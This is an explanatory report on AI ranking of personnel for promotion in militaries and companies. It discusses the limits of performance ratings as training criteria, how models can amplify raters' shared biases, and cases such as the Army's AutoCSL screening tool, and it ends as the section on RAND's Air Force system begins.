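# AI ranking of personnel for promotion and its effects on institutions

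## How institutions rank people, and where AI has entered

AI ranking of personnel is the use of software to score or order an institution's own members for promotion, pay or command. Such software, called a ranking system in this report, may make the decision or only inform the people who make it. Armies, companies and public agencies ranked their members long before they had computers, using supervisors' reports, examinations and panels of senior staff. Ranking systems use the same reports and often inform the same panels, so this section describes the older methods first.

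### Filling the upper posts from within

The American armed forces are the clearest case, because almost everyone joins at the bottom rank and Congress has written many of the rules into law. Officers normally start as second lieutenants or, in the Navy, ensigns. The exceptions are mostly doctors, lawyers and chaplains, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management*, a guide for legislators last updated in 2016. Above the rank of captain, the law caps the number of officers at each level, which gives the corps its pyramid shape. In February 2016 the services had 74,560 officers at captain's level, 11,161 at colonel's and 37 four-star generals and admirals. When Congress passed the current system in 1980, it expected about 80% of captains to make major, 70% of majors to make lieutenant colonel and 50% of lieutenant colonels to make colonel. Allowing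 for deaths and disability, about 18 of every 100 entrants would reach colonel even if nobody quit.

The choice of which 18 starts with the evaluation report, in which a superior describes how a person did in the current job. The Air Force produces these reports every year, and they often include a recommendation on what the officer should do next, as the National Academies' *Force Development, Utilization, and Retention* describes. The reports then go to a promotion board, a panel of seniors that reads records and decides or recommends who advances. The law requires at least five officers on the board, all from the candidates' own service and all of higher rank, according to *Promotion Boards*, a summary by the policy research organisation RAND. For promotion to captain and above, the board ranks every fully qualified officer from most to least qualified and recommends names from the top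 until the places run out. Congress intended this system to pass over some officers who were fit for the next rank. The House committee behind the 1980 law wrote that a system "working right" would inevitably do so.

An order-of-merit list is a standing ranking that an institution can use for many decisions. The US Army moved its senior sergeants to such lists around 2020. Minitrez (2020) explains in *NCO Evaluation Board Changes* that the annual board now ranks staff sergeants and above within their occupational specialty instead of selecting individuals. Personnel managers then use the list for training, assignments, promotion and retention. They "start from the top", as Dan Dailey, the Army's senior enlisted soldier, put it in Army Times' *The Army just completely revamped the way it promotes for senior NCOs* (2019). School managers, for example, offer the first seat to the top-ranked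 soldier and work down. Because sergeants need the schooling to qualify for their next promotion, a high place on this year's list helps them earn a high place later, and an error in one year's ranking can affect a soldier's career for a long time.

Many institutions also limit how many top ratings a supervisor can give. A supervisor with ten subordinates and only three "outstanding" ratings to give has to rank them, even if the form contains no ranking. This limit is separate from any cap on the number of positions at a given rank, such as colonel.

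Up-or-out rules make rankings matter more, because an officer passed over twice for the next rank normally has to leave. The Navy has used some version of these rules since 1916, and Congress extended them to all the services in 1947. The services can keep some of the people they need, and the Army has begun a pilot that one of its policy officials said "reduces the up-or-out pressure" (U.S. Army, *Army launches ‘adaptive promotion model’ pilot for officers*). Where the rules still apply, though, a low ranking amounts to a delayed dismissal, and nobody finds out how the dismissed officer would have done in the higher post.

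The competition can be stiff even without that rule. In January 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that it had chosen 640 new chief master sergeants, the top enlisted rank, from 2,445 eligible candidates, or about 26%.

### How promotion differs from hiring

Much of the research on selecting people concerns hiring and applies only partly to promotion. Employers hire using CVs written by the applicants and letters from people outside the firm, whereas institutions promote using records they wrote themselves, under their own rules about what to include. If those rules leave something out, outside documents are unlikely to supply it.

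The people who write the records also have a stake in the result. A manager may want to keep a valued subordinate or see a difficult one move elsewhere, and a team full of glowing reports reflects well on its leader. Colleagues who rate an employee may want the same job. *‘It’s very objective’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that at the food company Wonder, at least a dozen coworkers rate each employee every six months, and an AI system turns the ratings into a promotion recommendation.

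Promoted officers then help decide who is promoted next. The law requires board members to outrank the candidates and to come from the same service, so almost every military board consists of people whom earlier boards picked. They bring their own idea of a good officer, and their own success is part of the evidence for it. Promoted officers also write the evaluation reports of later candidates. Hiring has a weaker version of this, since recruits eventually interview other applicants but don't write their CVs.

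### Merit, predictor, criterion and validity

Personnel psychologists have a few terms for judging whether a selection method works, which the Air Force's promotion tests can illustrate. JBSA News' *Studies and Analysis Squadron develops fair, credible and valid promotion tests* (2024) describes the Weighted Airman Promotion System, under which airmen take written tests to compete for promotion to technical sergeant, a middle rank with supervisory duties. Suppose the Air Force wants to know whether an airman who scores high will make a good sergeant.

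The Air Force cares about merit, meaning how well each airman would do the higher job, but nobody can observe that on the day of the decision. The test score serves as the predictor, the measure used to forecast performance. To check it, the Air Force needs a later measure of success, called the criterion, such as the rating that each new sergeant's supervisor gives after a year. Validity is how closely the predictor tracks what it is meant to predict, and in practice researchers usually report it as the correlation between predictor and criterion. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless as a forecast, and 1 means it forecasts the ratings perfectly.

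Suppose a promotion test has a validity of 0.3, meaning that its scores correlate at 0.3 with later performance ratings. This figure is only for illustration, and the example assumes that both scores and ratings follow a bell curve. An airman who scores one standard deviation above average on the test is ahead of about 84% of the field, but the best forecast for that airman's later rating is only 0.3 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 62%. Such a test is useful across hundreds of promotions, even though it is a weak basis for judging any one person.

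A recent Air Force error shows the difference between merit and a test score used to predict it. The Washington Examiner's *Air Force cancels 135 promotions over ‘highly unprecedented’ testing error* reports that the Air Force found 27 miskeyed answers in a test for its security forces, who guard its bases. It withdrew 135 promotions it had already announced, while the quota stayed at 586. Correcting the test changed the scores and therefore the names on the promotion list, but the airmen's ability stayed the same.

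A flawed criterion is harder to catch than a flawed answer key. People can check an answer key against the right answers, but the criterion is what they use to check the predictor. If supervisors give their best ratings to sergeants they see often, a test that happens to favour conspicuous people will show good validity, and that statistic will be correct but will be little evidence of who does the job well.

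### Three kinds of ranking system

Institutions now describe at least three kinds of software as AI for promotion, and the definition of success comes from a different source in each.

Some of this software applies rules that screen for eligibility. A programmer writes down the requirements, such as a particular course or a period in command, and the software checks each record against them. MeriTalk describes the US Army's screen for sergeants' boards as working this way. The points and cutoff scores the Army uses to promote junior sergeants work in much the same way, and they need no AI. The rule may be a bad one, or a certificate may be missing from the file, but a candidate who is passed over can at least read the rule and dispute it.

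Models trained on past decisions learn to score records from examples rather than from such a list of requirements. Developers give the model old records along with the board's decision or score for each person. The model adjusts its internal numbers until it can reproduce those outcomes from the records, then scores new records in the same way. A high score therefore means that a record resembles those that earlier boards liked, which is evidence of merit only to the extent that those boards were right. The Army has for several years used an algorithm of this type to help decide which officers to invite to its selection programme for battalion commanders. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023) covers this use.

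General language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need no promotion data from the institution. A manager can paste in a year of reviews and ask whether the employee is ready to move up. The answer depends partly on the manager's question and partly on what the model learned about good employees in training. No one at the firm has chosen a criterion for readiness, and usually no one has measured the validity of the model's judgments. This is also the easiest kind of AI ranking to adopt because it requires no procurement or data team, so a company can end up ranking employees this way without its head of personnel knowing. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) noted that workplace training and policies for generative AI were still rare.

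One product may well combine all three, using an eligibility rule to screen candidates, a learned model to score them and a chatbot to write summaries. Calling a promotion process "AI" therefore explains very little about how it works.

### Use in late 2026

The most discussed military case became public on 8 May 2026, when David Wolfe, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, said at a Military Officers Association of America event that the service was exploring uses of AI that included screening and ranking for promotion boards. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reports that Wolfe had begun assembling an "AI Action Team" in December 2025, which had grown from about 30 people to about 100. He said the Air Force was "not letting AI pick", only automating background work so that a human reader would find each record "easy to see, easy to discern".

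The Air Force has not given enough detail to show how much that assurance covers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*, Wolfe said that the experiments looked at how the service had run promotion boards and picked people for awards in the past. That could mean studying old procedures to speed them up. It could also mean training a model on old choices, in which case the software would carry the earlier boards' preferences into the new board's reading, whoever casts the votes. The scope is also unclear. Military Times describes experiments on officer boards, while Mickey Addison, a retired Air Force colonel writing in MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, says that they cover enlisted boards too. Addison added that the Air Force Personnel Center had issued no formal statement.

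Army officials also plan to use AI in promotion boards. They said in October 2025 that they would start with sergeants' boards and would need new authority from Congress before extending the tools to officers, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. The Navy said in April 2026 that it was expanding a pilot program that recommends a sailor's next job. The program doesn't recommend promotions, but the right job often leads to one.

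Companies publish less about their methods. IBM uses algorithms to recommend raises, and its managers reject fewer than 5% of the recommendations, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Firms increasingly use AI to monitor and evaluate staff* (2026). A rate that low could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that managers have stopped checking them. Other employers assess the work itself. Co-op Legal Services analyses and scores customer calls, and Walmart assigns tasks and tracks whether workers complete them. Such data can end up in the file used for a later promotion decision.

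*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports the best available survey of managers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The questions covered 15 uses of software in management, including four for evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work and keeping a performance leaderboard. About 90% of the American firms surveyed had at least one of these evaluation tools, compared with 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had tools for rewarding good work and 14% had tools for sanctioning poor work.

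The OECD survey is good evidence that software already shapes how many firms judge their staff, and that the United States is far ahead of Europe and Japan. It does not measure how often an algorithm affects who gets promoted, because promotion is not among the 15 uses it covers. The OECD also counts software that involves no AI, and it attributes its high totals partly to that broad definition. Of the managers surveyed, 60% thought the tools improved their decisions, but 28% of those using them said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision turned out wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

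Surveys that do ask about promotion come from companies with something to sell. Resume Builder, a careers website, found in mid-2025 that around 60% of managers relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports, and that 77% of those managers used it for promotions, according to Fortune's *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (2025). Together, these figures imply that about 46% of all the managers surveyed used AI for promotions. HiBob, which sells personnel software, put the share at 51% in November 2026, based on a survey of human-resources professionals covered in The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026). HiBob also reported that 57% of those who used AI to review personnel decisions had reconsidered someone they first passed over, a finding that suits its commercial interests.

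A third vendor survey, by Headway, found lower use. According to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a performance review, compared with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The questions differ too much to show a trend, and "using AI" for a promotion could mean anything from tidying a paragraph to asking for a ranked list. A fair but low-confidence estimate from the vendor surveys is that between a third and a half of managers use AI in or around these decisions.

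In nearly all of these cases, the institution responds to worries about the software by saying that a human still decides. But a board or manager who starts from a score also starts from a definition of success, which a programmer wrote, the software learned from earlier boards' choices, or a chatbot picked up from text. This leaves open which qualities earn a high score and how an institution changes after years of promoting the people who score well.

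## What performance ratings and past promotions measure

Anyone who builds or checks a ranking system needs a record of who has done well. That record is usually either supervisors' ratings or a list of the people earlier boards promoted, and both are opinions. Psychologists have long studied how well such opinions reflect merit, and their results bear directly on what software can learn from such records.

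### The criterion problem

In 1949 the psychologist Robert L. Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of a selection programme. For an army choosing colonels, it would cover everything a colonel contributes in peace and war, including effects that appear years later in the officers the colonel trained. Nobody can measure all of this. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) makes the same point about actual job performance, which no one can simply count or score.

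Institutions therefore use stand-ins for job performance, and psychologists call the difficulty of choosing a good one the criterion problem. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, traced the problem to the lack of a further standard for checking the criterion. Without one, somebody has to judge which kinds of performance the organisation values.

American military psychologists faced this problem during the Second World War. The Army Air Forces wanted 30,000 new pilots a year, but about 61% of cadets had failed flight training in the decade before 1936. Psychologists built a set of aptitude tests and checked whether the scores predicted who would complete advanced training. As part of that check, the service admitted 1,311 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores. According to the National Research Council, everyone in the lowest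 of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest.

Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins then asked whether their own tests also identified good combat pilots. They had 2,872 experienced pilots in the Pacific each name two men they would gladly fly beside and two they would not. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree. A parallel Army Air Forces study, whose measures included strike photographs and ratings of combat effectiveness, reached the same conclusion.

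The contrast is probably a little unfair to the tests. Most weak candidates never reached combat, which narrows the range of scores and lowers their correlation with combat performance, and nominations by fellow pilots are also a matter of opinion. But the services had chosen the tests because they predicted success in training. They later looked for evidence that the tests also identified pilots who fought well, and found none.

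In *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), Brogden and Taylor complained that their profession insisted on validating tests but gave little systematic thought to the criteria, the measures it validated them against. They divided the possible faults of a criterion into four classes: contamination, deficiency, unequal scale units and wrong weights. Today's officer evaluation reports have examples of all four. The details come from *Military Officer Performance* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

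Criterion contamination means that the criterion reflects things other than merit. An Army rater may give the top rating to no more than 50% of the officers of a given grade, counted over the rater's whole career. One officer told GAO that raters may therefore withhold high ratings from officers close to retirement and save them for people whose careers they can still advance. The retiring officer then appears to have performed worse because of a retirement date.

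Criterion deficiency means that the criterion leaves out parts of merit. Only an officer's superiors write and review these reports. If they see only the unit's results, a captain who trains lieutenants well and one who exhausts them to make the unit look good can receive the same report.

Brogden and Taylor's remaining classes concern how ratings are scaled and combined. The Navy's form describes the performance that deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5, but not a 2 or a 4, so the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. The Marine Corps grades officers on 14 attributes and averages the grades for those the rater observed, giving each the same weight even if some matter far more at the next rank.

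Contamination and deficiency do the most damage to a ranking system. A model trained on contaminated ratings will reward the contaminant whenever the record contains any trace of it. If the ratings leave out how well an officer develops subordinates, the model can't learn from them that this matters, even if the file is full of evidence about it.

### How much of a rating reflects the rater

Researchers can study what a rating measures by having several people rate the same manager on several qualities. Whatever all the raters agree on probably reflects something about the manager. If only one rater gives the manager high scores across planning, technical skill and dealing with people, that pattern comes from the rater. The remaining variation is random error.

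*Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) applied this logic to two data sets covering about 4,500 managers. Each manager was rated on three aspects of performance by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The individual rater's habits accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one set and 53% in the other. The manager's actual performance, as far as the method could detect it, accounted for 21% and 25%.

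These ratings were for training and development, with no promotion at stake. Supervisors might rate more carefully when careers depend on the result, but they also have more reason to skew their ratings, so it would be risky to assume that the figures would improve.

Psychologists spent decades trying to fix the problem with better forms. They replaced bare numbers with descriptions of behaviour at each point on the scale. In one design they hid the qualities being rated, shuffled the descriptions and had somebody else calculate the score. The National Research Council concluded that the results were disappointing. Later efforts to train raters to observe more systematically or keep diaries brought no dramatic or consistent gain in precision either. A company that puts its old appraisal form into new software will probably get the same ratings.

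A simpler check is whether two supervisors agree about the same employee. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, combined the available studies and found an average correlation of .52 between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Researchers have since disputed both the number and its meaning. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) reports agreement of .68 for non-managerial jobs and recommends against using one average for all kinds of work. The result is encouraging for rating clerks and technicians, but most candidates for senior posts already manage others.

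Researchers dispute whether disagreement between supervisors is error. One supervisor may see an employee dealing with clients while another sees the same person organising deliveries, and both may be right. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues tried to allow for this in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, which used supervisors' ratings from a British manufacturer and a mix of other British firms. Rater-related effects accounted for at least 49% of the variation in ratings, and a general judgment of the employee accounted for at least 27%.

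The usual calculation of reliability treats all rater-related variation as error. Jackson and colleagues instead counted between a third and two-fifths of the systematic part of that variation as real information about the employee, which brought reliability closer to accepted levels. They took that share from research on job simulations, where observers watch the same person in different exercises, so applying it to ordinary workplaces is an educated guess. Most of the rater-related variation still counts as error under their method.

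In *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010) raised a different objection, which matters more for AI. They argued that earlier work had overlooked views shared by raters at the same level. They analysed two large samples, including one of 2,350 managers from earlier research, with a statistical model that separated one boss's quirks from the perspective bosses share. The shared perspective explained 30% of the variation in bosses' ratings in one sample and 21% in the other. Performance that raters at every level recognised explained only about 4% of the variation across all the ratings.

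Scullen and colleagues had found only small effects of this kind. Hoffman and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier statistical method, which they said could count a shared perspective as performance. Their own estimates also depend on a model, and adding the general performance factor barely improved the model's fit to the data. The 4% figure is therefore less certain than the broader finding that bosses tend to agree with one another in ways that subordinates only partly share. After the researchers removed individual quirks and random error, the bosses' view correlated at about .86 with the peers' view but only about .55 with the subordinates'.

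Whether the bosses' view is a bias remains open. Lance and colleagues (2008) argued that researchers may have been wrong to treat differences between groups of raters as contamination, since each group could be seeing a real part of the job. For example, a boss knows whether a manager delivers on time, while the manager's subordinates know how much strain that puts on the team.

When a model is trained on thousands of ratings from hundreds of supervisors, individual quirks largely cancel out, as when one supervisor favours talkers and another dislikes them. A taste common to most supervisors doesn't cancel, however many records are added, and the model can't distinguish it from merit. The 21% to 30% that supervisors share is therefore a larger concern for AI ranking than the individual quirks, even though the quirks make up more of any single rating.

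### Whether officer evaluations follow the services' goals

An institution can try to shape what its raters have in common by telling them what to value. GAO examined how far the American services do this in their evaluations of about 215,000 officers. It drew 11 recommended practices from research and from the methods of public and private employers, then compared each service's policies with them. One practice was to align what is expected of each person with the organisation's goals, meaning the results it wants within a set period.

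Only the Army's system met that standard. The Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force had goals, but their evaluation policies did not link what was expected of an officer to those goals or tell raters to do so. Air Force officials replied that they rate officers on ten leadership qualities, under headings such as executing the mission and leading people. The auditors found that the documents linked these qualities to the service's core values, which GAO treats as a moral code rather than results to achieve. A Marine Corps official pointed to unit missions, but his example did not connect the mission to a goal.

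In this scheme an officer can get excellent marks for character and leadership without anyone asking whether the unit achieved what the service needed that year. Raters therefore have to rely on their own idea of a good officer, and a model trained on their reports will learn that idea.

The audit is limited as evidence on merit because it compared policies with a list of good practices and did not compare ratings with how officers later performed. The Navy's raters may judge well without written goals, and the Army's alignment does not prevent its cap on top ratings from distorting individual reports. The 19 promotion board members interviewed said the reports gave them enough information, but some of the 31 other officers interviewed said misused or overused wording could hide where an officer needed to improve. Both groups were small, and GAO did not treat their views as representative.

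The recommendation that all four services develop a plan to evaluate their evaluation systems is perhaps the most useful one for anyone planning to train a model. The Defense Department generally agreed with the recommendations. Until the services carry out such evaluations, a developer who uses officer reports as the criterion has little basis for saying how well those reports measure merit.

### Predicting merit or predicting promotion

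A past promotion shows that somebody decided to promote the person, usually after reading that person's performance ratings. Anyone can verify that the promotion happened, but that doesn't make it a firmer criterion than the ratings. Research on assessment centres shows how hard it is to tell whether a method predicts merit or only the decision to promote.

An assessment centre puts candidates through one to three days of exercises that imitate a manager's job, such as working through an in-tray or joining a group discussion with no appointed leader. Assessors, often managers from the same firm, watch and give each candidate an overall rating. AT&T brought the method into industry in 1956. By the 1980s more than 2,000 organisations ran assessment centres, and many used them to choose whom to promote.

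In 1977 Richard Klimoski and William Strickland asked whether assessment centres were valid or "merely prescient". They suggested that assessors intuitively know what kind of person their organisation likes to promote and give that kind of person high ratings. The organisation later promotes the same kind of person, so researchers find a strong correlation between ratings and promotions. That correlation may show only that assessors can predict their colleagues' preferences.

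If Klimoski and Strickland were right, assessment centres should predict opinions about who should be promoted better than they predict performance. The results of *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) fit this prediction well. The paper combined 107 validity figures from several dozen studies and corrected for statistical problems such as unreliable ratings. It found a validity of .53 for ratings of a manager's potential and .36 for ratings of job performance.

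The results for career advancement, which included promotions and salary growth, fit less well. The corrected validity was .36 for both advancement and performance, although before correction it was slightly higher for advancement (.30, against .25 for performance). The difference disappears because Gaugler and colleagues raised the figure for performance to allow for considerable measurement error in the ratings, but assumed that advancement records contained none, having found no data on the point. If they had assumed some error in those records, advancement would have come out ahead again, so the comparison doesn't settle much.

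Gaugler and colleagues also tested for contamination, which can occur when the people who later rate or promote a candidate know the assessment centre's result. A boss who has seen a high score, for example, may rate the candidate more kindly. The study found no effect, though it is easy to read too much into this result. Studies with more potential for contamination did not report higher validity, and studies of centres in real use did not report higher validity than pure experiments. The one warning sign was that validity for rated potential, the .53 figure, tended to be higher when candidates had received feedback.

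Klimoski and Strickland's argument holds even if assessors tell later bosses nothing, because both can favour the same confident manner. Gaugler and colleagues acknowledged that assessors and later raters might share a picture of "a good manager" that their tests had not detected.

They also found that assessment centres that used psychologists as assessors had higher validity than those that used managers, which counts against the argument. If the correlation came mainly from knowing the firm's tastes, managers should have had the advantage. But psychologists who work for a firm may learn its tastes too, and only a few of the studies used psychologists alone, so the finding weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

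McEvoy and Beatty (1987), in *Unanswered Questions in Assessment Center Research*, followed about 50 managers in law enforcement for four years. Earlier performance ratings predicted later ones better than the assessment centre did. The centre also scored each manager on separate qualities, and these scores were unrelated to ratings of the same qualities on the job four years later. If the centre had measured a quality such as planning ability, its scores should have shown some relationship to the later ratings. McEvoy and Beatty took the lack of one as support for Klimoski and Strickland.

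With only 50 people in the sample, an observed correlation of .30 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about .02 to .53, so a modest relationship could easily go undetected. The success of the earlier ratings is also ambiguous, because good managers may stay good or the agency's supervisors may go on liking the same people. A ranking system that predicts next year's ratings from this year's would look accurate in either case.

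Shared taste plausibly explains part of the .53, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Separating it from merit would require a criterion that doesn't depend on the opinions of people with that taste, which these studies mostly lacked.

### What a model learns from a contaminated rating

A small calculation shows what happens when software learns from ratings that mix merit with taste. Suppose that a board responds to just two things about a candidate: merit, *M*, and visibility, *C*, meaning how well senior people know the candidate. The two are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The board's rating is

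*Y* = 0.4*M* + 0.6*C* + noise,

where the noise stands for luck, mood and the order in which the board reads the files. The rating also has a variance of 1. Merit supplies 0.4² = 0.16 of it, visibility supplies 0.6² = 0.36, and noise supplies the remaining 0.48. The board's ratings therefore correlate at .40 with merit and .60 with visibility.

Now a developer trains a model on a very large number of these ratings, using records that reveal both merit and visibility. Nothing in a record predicts the noise, so at best the model learns the systematic part, 0.4*M* + 0.6*C*, which has a variance of 0.52 and a standard deviation of about 0.72. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the model's correlations with merit (0.4/0.72 = .55), visibility (0.6/0.72 = .83) and the board's own ratings (0.52/0.72 = .72).

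The table also shows what happens if the institution promotes the top 10% by each method, assuming that everything follows a bell curve. The averages are in standard deviations above the average for the whole field.

| | Board's rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with merit | .40 | .55 |
| Correlation with visibility | .60 | .83 |
| Average merit of those promoted | 0.70 | 0.97 |
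| Average visibility of those promoted | 1.05 | 1.46 |
| Share of those promoted with below-average visibility | about 10% | about 1% |

The model's rankings are more valid than those of the board whose decisions it was trained on, but also more contaminated, because the model filters out the noise in those decisions. That noise had partly hidden both the board's judgment of merit and its preference for visible candidates. It had also let a few obscure candidates through by luck, and under the model almost none get through. A firm that checked only whether it was promoting better people would correctly find that it was, but could miss that it had nearly stopped promoting people its seniors didn't know.

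Gottfredson had pointed out long before that, given enough data, an unreliable criterion produces the same prediction formula as a reliable one, only with smaller weights, so the two formulas select the same people. This holds only if both criteria measure the same kind of performance. More data removes noise, but it does not change the 0.4 or the 0.6.

The example also shows why agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy. Two boards with the same tastes and separate noise would give ratings that correlate at .52, also the average that Viswesvaran and colleagues found for supervisors. Two boards that cared only about merit, with the same amount of noise, would have the same correlation, even though merit would make up 52% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 16% for the first pair.

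The calculation is too favorable to the model in one respect, because it assumes the record shows merit as clearly as visibility. Real files list awards, postings and who signed the report, but may contain much less about how well someone led. Suppose the file's only measure of merit is half merit and half error, while the raters know the candidates personally, as supervisors do. The model then relies even more on visibility. Its correlation with merit falls to .30, below the raters' .40, and its correlation with visibility rises to about .90. But if visible people also tend to be better at the higher job, rewarding visibility harms the institution less than the example implies.

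A model fitted to people's judgments can be more accurate than the people themselves. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied the judgments of 29 clinicians who had used personality-test profiles to decide whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. He fitted a simple weighted formula to each clinician's judgments. On average, the clinicians' judgments correlated at .28 with the actual diagnoses, while the formulas' predictions correlated at .31. Each formula contained only the clinician's own way of weighting the test scores, but applied it the same way every time.

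Robyn Dawes found a similar gain in a setting closer to promotion. A University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated at .19 with the faculty's later opinions of the students. A formula that imitated the committee reached .25. These gains are much smaller than the rise from .40 to .55 in the example, which is a reason not to expect too much from consistency alone.

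Dawes then ignored the committee's preferences and gave each piece of information in the application equal weight, which raised the correlation to .48. Imitating the committee had removed its inconsistency but kept its weights, which were the larger problem. Dawes could see this because he had a later outcome for comparison, although that outcome was itself a set of faculty ratings.

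## Models trained on past promotion decisions

Developers of promotion models have mostly had only boards' past decisions to work with, so they judge a model by how well it reproduces those decisions. Dawes, by contrast, could compare his committee's choices with how the students later did. Two American military systems have enough public documentation to serve as examples: AutoCSL, which the Army uses to screen candidates for battalion command, and the Personnel Records Scoring System, which RAND built for the Air Force.

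### How the Army screens candidates for battalion command

The Army chooses its battalion commanders in two stages. A board used to rank the eligible officers on their files and invite those near the top to the Command Assessment Program, several days of tests and interviews at Fort Knox. According to DefenseScoop, Al Eggerton, a senior personnel official, asked the Army's Human Resources Command whether automation could spare him from running two boards. Major Tom Malejko, the command's chief data scientist, built AutoCSL to automate the first stage.

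Malejko described AutoCSL as the first of several hurdles, meant to remove weak candidates so that senior officers can spend more time on the rest. It doesn't choose commanders, but an officer it removes never reaches the tests and interviews that might have shown the officer's file to be misleading.

Malejko's team discarded most of the evaluation report and kept the three items that board members mainly look at:

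- the senior rater's narrative, a few hundred characters of free text
- the senior rater's "block check", a forced choice in which at most 49% of officers can get the top box
- the immediate rater's block check, which has a similar limit

Two of the three come from the senior rater. Lytell, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Retention of Racial-Ethnic Minorities in the Regular Army*, interviewed Army unit leaders and found that senior raters' opinions weigh heavily in promotion decisions, although it is not always clear how a particular senior rater judges potential. AutoCSL therefore carries over those opinions and whatever influenced them.

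The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. One question might be whether the senior rater ticked the top box, and the next whether the narrative contains a certain phrase. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the records, so the trees make different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels out many of those mistakes.

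Malejko's team chose this method over more complex ones because it was about as accurate and easier to explain. Senior leaders could see why an officer had scored well and agree that it made sense, which helped win them over. Colonel Kristin Saling, who directed the unit, had reason to worry about acceptance. She said that when she visited Google in 2019, its staff told her of "a lot of cultural resistance" to automating personnel work.

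The team trained the forest on about 300,000 past evaluations. The trained model scored 96.4% of individual evaluations within half a point of a score a human had given. For the fiscal 2025 command selection, the team ran the model on a Thursday night, sent the ranked list to the Army's branches on Friday morning and had an approved list of invitations by about 2 p.m. The human process had taken up to eight weeks. The model produced roughly as many invitations as boards had in earlier years. Leaders made a little more than a dozen substitutions to add officers they thought it had overlooked.

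The team also examined cases where the model's scores were far from the human scores. Saling said that in some of them a reviewer had missed something, had been unusually harsh or had marked an officer down because the rater wrote badly. This is plausible, since a model that learns from many reviewers averages out one reviewer's severity. But the people who judged the model fairer had also built it.

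The 96.4% figure is hard to interpret because DefenseScoop does not give the scoring scale, and half a point is a much larger error on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point scale. Its meaning also depends on how much the human scores vary. If 80% of them lay within half a point of the average, a program that gave every evaluation the average score would be right 80% of the time by the same measure.

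An officer's file also contains many evaluations. If the model's score is off by more than half a point on 3.6% of them, and these errors are independent, an officer with ten evaluations has about a 31% chance of at least one such error. A single error would do little harm, because one bad score among ten moves the total only slightly. Errors that recur across the same officer's evaluations are more serious.

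### The missing military intelligence officers

The Army made an error of this more serious kind. Major General Hope Rampy, the head of Human Resources Command, said in October 2025 that the algorithm had left out military intelligence officers one year because of the wording certain branches use in their evaluations. According to Task & Purpose, staff had to invite more than 30 officers by hand.

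Rampy did not explain the mechanism in detail, but it could work as follows. Suppose infantry raters call their best officers "lethal" while intelligence raters call theirs "incisive". If the training data contain 20 infantry reports for every intelligence report, the model gets plenty of evidence that boards like "lethal" officers and very little about "incisive" ones. It then gives an outstanding intelligence officer middling scores on report after report.

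Malejko's team retrains AutoCSL once a year on the latest evaluations so that it picks up new terms and new types of unit. According to MeriTalk, Rampy credited this retraining with cutting the number of wrongly excluded officers from more than 30 in the bad year to fewer than five a year.

The improvement is probably real, but the count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed. When a whole branch does badly, its managers are likely to complain. If the model had instead missed one good officer in each of 30 specialties, perhaps nobody would have seen a pattern.

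### The pilot for sergeants' boards

In October 2025 the Army announced that it was extending this kind of screening to boards for sergeants. Rampy said these boards must read thousands of records and give every soldier a place on the order-of-merit list, including those with no real chance of promotion. The software is supposed to remove those soldiers' records early.

Of the two press accounts of the Army's system, MeriTalk's describes only an eligibility check, while Task & Purpose's also reports an algorithm that automatically scores evaluation reports. A sergeant can dispute a missing course more easily than a low score for the narrative in an evaluation report.

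The pilot's current status is unclear, and the Army does not appear to have published any results. The boards themselves have continued, since the U.S. Army's *MILPER Number* (2026), a personnel message, scheduled an evaluation board for sergeants major at Fort Knox for 12 August 2026. *Army Human Resources continuous transformation* (Nieves, 2026), an official account of the Army's personnel reforms, mentions AI for routine actions and inquiries but not the pilot. In August, *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Human Resources Command had also approved AI agents from the software company Salesforce, but for administrative work.

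### How RAND's system turns text into a prediction

RAND's work for the Air Force began with a prototype, described in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021). The prototype needed a large sample of the narratives in officers' performance reports, along with labels from promotion boards showing which narratives described the best performance.

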